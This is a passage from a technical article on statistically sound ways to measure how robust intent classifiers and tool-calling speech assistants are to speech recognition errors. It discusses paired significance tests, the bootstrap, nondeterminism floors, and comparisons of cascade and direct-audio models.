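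A model can lose more accuracy than another when the input is altered and still score higher on the altered input. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 maths questions with its reasoning mode off and then on. Reasoning raised accuracy from 78.7% to 88.4% on the original questions, and from 51.7% to 54.9% on the same questions compressed into textbook wording. Compression therefore lowered accuracy by 33.5 points with reasoning and 27.0 points without it, so reasoning seems to make the model more fragile if only the drops are compared.

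Scoring only the requests that every model got right gives all the models the same denominator, but each weak model that the tester adds makes the set of requests smaller and easier. A fair report would give the scores on these shared requests together with each model's accuracy on all the altered transcripts.

The errors also need to be independent of the models under test. If inputs are selected because model A fails on them, model A will do badly by construction, while model B may handle many of them. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) avoids this problem. Human editors or automatic rules altered requests for flights, music and similar services, for example by changing "book a flight" to "reserve a flight", without checking whether any model failed on the new wording. Back transcription has the same advantage as long as every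 NLU model receives the same transcripts.

If each assistant uses its own recogniser, the tester is comparing whole systems, and the condition h(s) ≠ r(s) selects different requests for each assistant. Scoring all requests ensures that every assistant is compared on the same set.

### Whether the difference could be chance

On the 50 shared requests, the strong model failed on 4 and the weak model on 5. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, can estimate whether such a difference means anything. It ignores requests on which both models succeeded or both failed. If A is the number that only the first model got right and B the number that only the second got right, the statistic is

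χ² = (A − B)² / (A + B)

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and a value above 3.84 should occur less than 5% of the time. When there are few disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better.

Suppose both models failed on 2 of the same requests. Then the strong model alone failed on 2 others, and the weak model alone failed on 3. Five coin tosses always split at least as unevenly as 3 to 2, so the result is no evidence of a difference. Even with ten times as many requests and the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 20 and the statistic would be only 2.0.

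McNemar's test works for any yes-or-no result for each request. A tester comparing R123, for instance, would use "the outcome stayed the same" as the result. Wang and colleagues used the test to compare edits to different kinds of words in the same requests, with "the agent chose the right action" as the result.

It can't compare two R1 scores that cover different requests. For those, the tester can use a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with another sample of requests:

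1. Draw as many requests as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each request drawn, take all of its results, from both models and in every voice.
3. Recalculate both scores and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

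An easy mistake in the second step is to draw single recordings instead of whole requests, which can make the interval too narrow. For example, Laskar and colleagues had six synthetic voices read each of the 313 requests in one of their tests, which makes 1,878 recordings. If a model tends to succeed or fail on the same request in every voice, these recordings contain much less information than 1,878 separate requests would. Drawing whole requests takes this into account.

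The bootstrap measures uncertainty but does not correct for unequal denominators. With a large enough test set, it would give high confidence that the weak model's R1 of 0.90 is higher than the strong model's 0.80.

Testing many pairs of models also produces false alarms. Four models make six pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, two models that don't differ still have a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to. To limit these false alarms, Hu et al. and Wang et al. apply the Holm correction. With six comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. At the first comparison that misses its threshold, the tester stops and treats that difference and all remaining ones as unproven.

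### Answers that change on their own

A language model can give different answers to the same text. When Hu and colleagues scored the same unaltered questions twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. They had set the models to always pick the most probable next token, which in principle should produce the same answer each time. They attribute the flips to how the software groups questions into batches and to the varying order in which it adds numbers. Tiny rounding differences can then change which of two nearly equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer may differ as a result.

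The researchers compared spoken and typed input using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks and all 164 from a coding benchmark, with 17 kinds of alteration. They ran the five models on every version with five random seeds and compared each answer with the same model's answer to the unaltered question.

Rewriting questions as speech or as cleaned-up dictation lowered accuracy by 9.7% on average, while typing errors lowered it by 3.0%. On maths and code questions, where the model had to construct an answer, the spoken versions scored 6 to 7 points below the typed ones. There was no clear difference on multiple-choice questions.

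Fillers such as "um" explain only part of the accuracy loss from speech. Adding them to a written question lowered accuracy by 4.4%, but removing them from casual speech recovered nothing. Researchers closely read 20 casual-speech failures, all on maths questions, and found no arithmetic mistakes. In 11 of the failures, the model had dropped a fact or attached it to the wrong thing. For example, one question about two discs began "A DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks". In the rambling spoken version, the model applied the limit of 1,000 to both discs together and answered 509 remaining plays instead of 1,509.

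The 3.0% loss from typing errors is a net change, so the fact that it is smaller than the 7.5% of answers that flipped does not show that typing errors have no effect. Random flips go in both directions and mostly cancel out in an average, especially over thousands of answers.

The flips don't cancel out in scores that compare answers one by one. If half of them go from right to wrong, those flips affect 3.75% of all questions. For a model with 60% accuracy, about the average in the study, this would be 6.25% of its right answers. Its R1 would therefore be about 0.94 even with no recognition errors.

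A tester can measure this floor by running the reference texts twice and calculating the same score from the two runs. If random changes and recognition errors strike independently, and neither undoes the other, dividing gives a rough correction:

adjusted R123 = R123 / R123 from two runs on the same text

Here is how it could affect a comparison between two hypothetical models:

| | Model E | Model F |
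|---|---|---|
| R123 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| R123 from two runs on the same text | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Adjusted R123 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Model E has the higher unadjusted score, but recognition errors affect model F less, because most of F's changes would have happened without them. The unadjusted score is still worth publishing, because users of F get an unpredictable assistant whatever the cause. The correction is also probably too generous. A model may be nearly undecided on some requests, and random changes and recognition errors would then tend to affect the same requests, so the correction would hide part of the recogniser's effect.

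The 7.5% figure shouldn't serve as a floor for other tests. A model has more chances to diverge in a long solution to a maths problem than in a short tool call. But the figure also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which R123 counts. Older classifiers such as XLM-RoBERTa choose a label in one step instead of writing an answer token by token, so their floor is presumably close to zero. Comparing one of them with a language model without measuring both floors would count the language model's random changes as fragility.

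Wang and colleagues repeated only 50 requests, too few to measure the baseline rate at which outcomes change when a request is repeated. They don't report how many outcomes changed, but even if none did, the true share of unstable requests could be as high as about 6%.

### Models that never produce a transcript

A direct-audio model produces no recognised text h(s), so a tester can't apply the condition h(s) ≠ r(s). The simplest solution is to redefine the outcome before, b(s), as the model's output when given the correct text of the request, and the outcome after, a(s), as its output when given a recording of the same request. Every request is then included in the six scores, whose definitions are otherwise unchanged.

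Scoring a model on all requests, instead of only those with altered transcripts, raises its scores because the added requests are easy to transcribe. The XLM-RoBERTa intent model with FastSpeech has an R123 of 0.80 on the 1,150 altered transcripts and 0.92 on all 2,974 test utterances. A tester comparing a cascade with a direct-audio model therefore has to score both on all requests.

A recogniser that belongs to neither system would be a fairer way to pick out difficult recordings. If the test uses only requests that the cascade's own recogniser got wrong, it will consist entirely of the cascade's mistakes, and many of those recordings may have given the direct-audio model no difficulty.

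The new definition also changes what the scores measure. In a cascade, the NLU model receives text for both the original and the altered input, so only a difference in the text (or randomness) can change its outcome. A direct-audio model may recognize every word correctly and still produce a different outcome because the request arrived as speech. If a model accepts no text, the tester has to use a clear recording as the original input and a noisy one as the altered input, which measures only the effect of noise.

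Laskar and colleagues compared three models on requests from Confetti, a benchmark of tool calls in conversation. They gave the models the requests as correct text, as audio, and as transcripts from the speech recogniser GPT-4o-Transcribe. The score gives partial credit for text arguments that are close to the correct ones.

| Model | Correct text | Direct audio | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
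| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

The cascade did slightly better than direct audio with Gemini and slightly worse with the other two models. Laskar and colleagues conclude that neither design is better in general. Even the differences within each model may be due to chance, because they are only 0.4 to 1.5 points on 313 requests. If one design was right and the other wrong on 15% of the requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. Averaging over six voices lowers it somewhat, but probably not enough to show which design is better for any of the three models.

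A developer who builds a cascade can also use a stronger text model. Qwen3-32B, which accepts only text, scored 70.7 on the correct text. If it lost 3.3 points on transcripts, as Qwen3-Omni did, it would score about 67, compared with Qwen3-Omni's 60.4 on audio. The choice of text model could therefore matter more than the choice between a cascade and direct audio.

Laskar and colleagues also sorted the C→I failures, in which a model made exactly the right call from text but not from a recording of the same request, into four types:

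| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from text to audio, in points | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| C→I failures | 229 | 254 | 329 |
| As a share of 1,878 recordings | 12.2% | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Wrong argument value | 57.2% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
| Wrong decision about using a tool | 25.8% | 37.4% | 30.4% |
| Wrong tool | 11.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Missing or invalid arguments | 5.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% |

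Qwen3-Omni had the smallest drop in average score from text to audio, but the most C→I failures. Partial credit explains part of this discrepancy, since a call with one wrong value counts as a failure but loses only some of its points. The rest must come from requests that the model handled better from audio than from text.

Some of those gains and losses are probably random. The researchers set the temperature to 0.6 where the models allowed it, so those models did not always pick the most probable token. Without knowing how often Qwen3-Omni changes its call when it reads the same text twice, nobody can tell how many of the 329 failures the audio caused.

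Every request in this test needed a tool, yet wrong decisions about using one made up 26% to 37% of the failures. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where a text model read transcripts with a deliberate error, the same kind of mistake made up only 8% of failures. The requests and models differ, so this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that speech changes a direct-audio model's behaviour in ways that mishearing doesn't explain. Laskar and colleagues likewise suspect that better recognition alone would not close the gap.

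The results of Peng and colleagues appear to favour direct audio much more clearly, but they compare large commercial models with an open one. The direct-audio models Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4o-Audio got 69.0% and 68.3% of calls completely right, while the best cascade, Qwen3-32B with Whisper, got 49.0%. Their version of Whisper also had a WER of 13.69%, so a better recogniser might have recovered some of the loss.

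Only Qwen2.5-Omni was tested in both designs. It scored 49.0% in one and 48.8% in the other, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which design. Training on about 4,500 synthetic requests had a far larger effect, raising the model's accuracy from audio to 74.2%, higher than that of either commercial model. The same automatic process generated the training and test requests, which may have helped, although the trained model also led on functions absent from its training data (75.1%, against 71.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro).

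### Rankings that depend on the outcome

Even with the same requests and a known floor, which model does better can depend on which part of the outcome the tester compares. On Confetti, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live scored 70.4 and GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 59.2. Laskar and colleagues also used When2Call, which tests whether a model knows when to call a tool, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 led by 71.9 to 63.4. The smaller GPT-Realtime-Mini trailed Gemini by 29 points on Confetti but led it by 5 on When2Call.

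Every request in Confetti needs a tool, so the test also can't show whether a model calls tools too readily. On When2Call, Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the cases that needed a tool but only 43.9% of those that didn't.

The 2023 competition run by Kubis and colleagues showed a similar reversal within a single dataset. Their baseline used separate XLM-RoBERTa models for intents and slots. The winning entry used mBART, a multilingual text-generation model, to produce the domain, intent and slots together.

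| | XLM-RoBERTa baseline | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Intent correct | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| Whole command correct | 68.2% | 75.4% |
| Whole command, English | 68.6% | 56.9% |
| Whole command, Spanish | 59.5% | 88.4% |
| Whole command, Polish | 76.7% | 79.9% |

Overall, the baseline was better at intents, while mBART was better at slots and therefore at whole commands. For an English assistant, however, the baseline was the better choice on both measures. mBART had trouble with English numbers written as words, and its intent accuracy on requests containing "hundred" was 42 points below the baseline's.

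These results show which model was more accurate on the competition's test data, but not which was more robust. The organisers didn't publish matching results for the correct text, so mBART's trouble with "hundred" may be unrelated to recognition errors.

Different alterations also affect different parts of the command. Sengupta and colleagues tested a BERT-based model that predicted intents and slots together. On flight requests, paraphrasing lowered intent accuracy from about 98% to 78%, but the F-score for slots fell only from about 95 to 90. Putting the requests in capital letters lowered the slot score to 23 and intent accuracy to 72%. These alterations imitate typed text and the model is old, but a recogniser that paraphrases speech might similarly harm intent prediction more than slot prediction, and one that formats names unusually might do the reverse.

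A test of intents alone can miss much of the effect of speech recognition errors, as recent results from Peng and colleagues show. When Qwen3-32B was given Whisper's transcripts instead of the correct text, the share of calls with the right function only fell from 93.0% to 92.7%, but the share of completely correct calls fell from 64.0% to 49.0%.

The two best commercial models also rank differently depending on the measure. GPT-4o-Audio chose the right function more often than Gemini-2.5-Pro (94.1% against 91.3%), but Gemini got slightly more whole calls right (69.0% against 68.3%). Gemini's lead came from requests that omit a value, which the model has to mark as missing. In the simpler set of these requests, Gemini got 48.0% of calls right and GPT-4o-Audio got 36.0%.

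Some of that gap may come from the scoring rule. When asked to set a reminder for "this Friday", GPT-4o-Audio made up a time, which is a real mistake. But when a user wanted to change the destination of a train order, the model asked for the order number. This also counted as wrong, because the expected answer was a function call with the order number marked as missing. There would be no reason to penalise that reply in a product that lets the agent ask questions.

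The format of the outcome can matter as much as the model. Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same written requests, once with lists of intents and slots to choose from and once with function definitions. It got 69.7% of the outcomes completely right with the lists and 85.7% with the function definitions, although its accuracy on intents was nearly the same (96.0% and 97.6%). In one example, the model interpreted a dentist appointment correctly but put the time in a slot called `start_time`, where the annotation had `time`.

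An older NLU model that returns slots could look worse than a tool-calling agent simply because its labels are easier to confuse. To compare the two fairly, a tester can convert each system's output into the action the assistant would carry out, such as creating a calendar entry with a title, time and place, and compare those actions.
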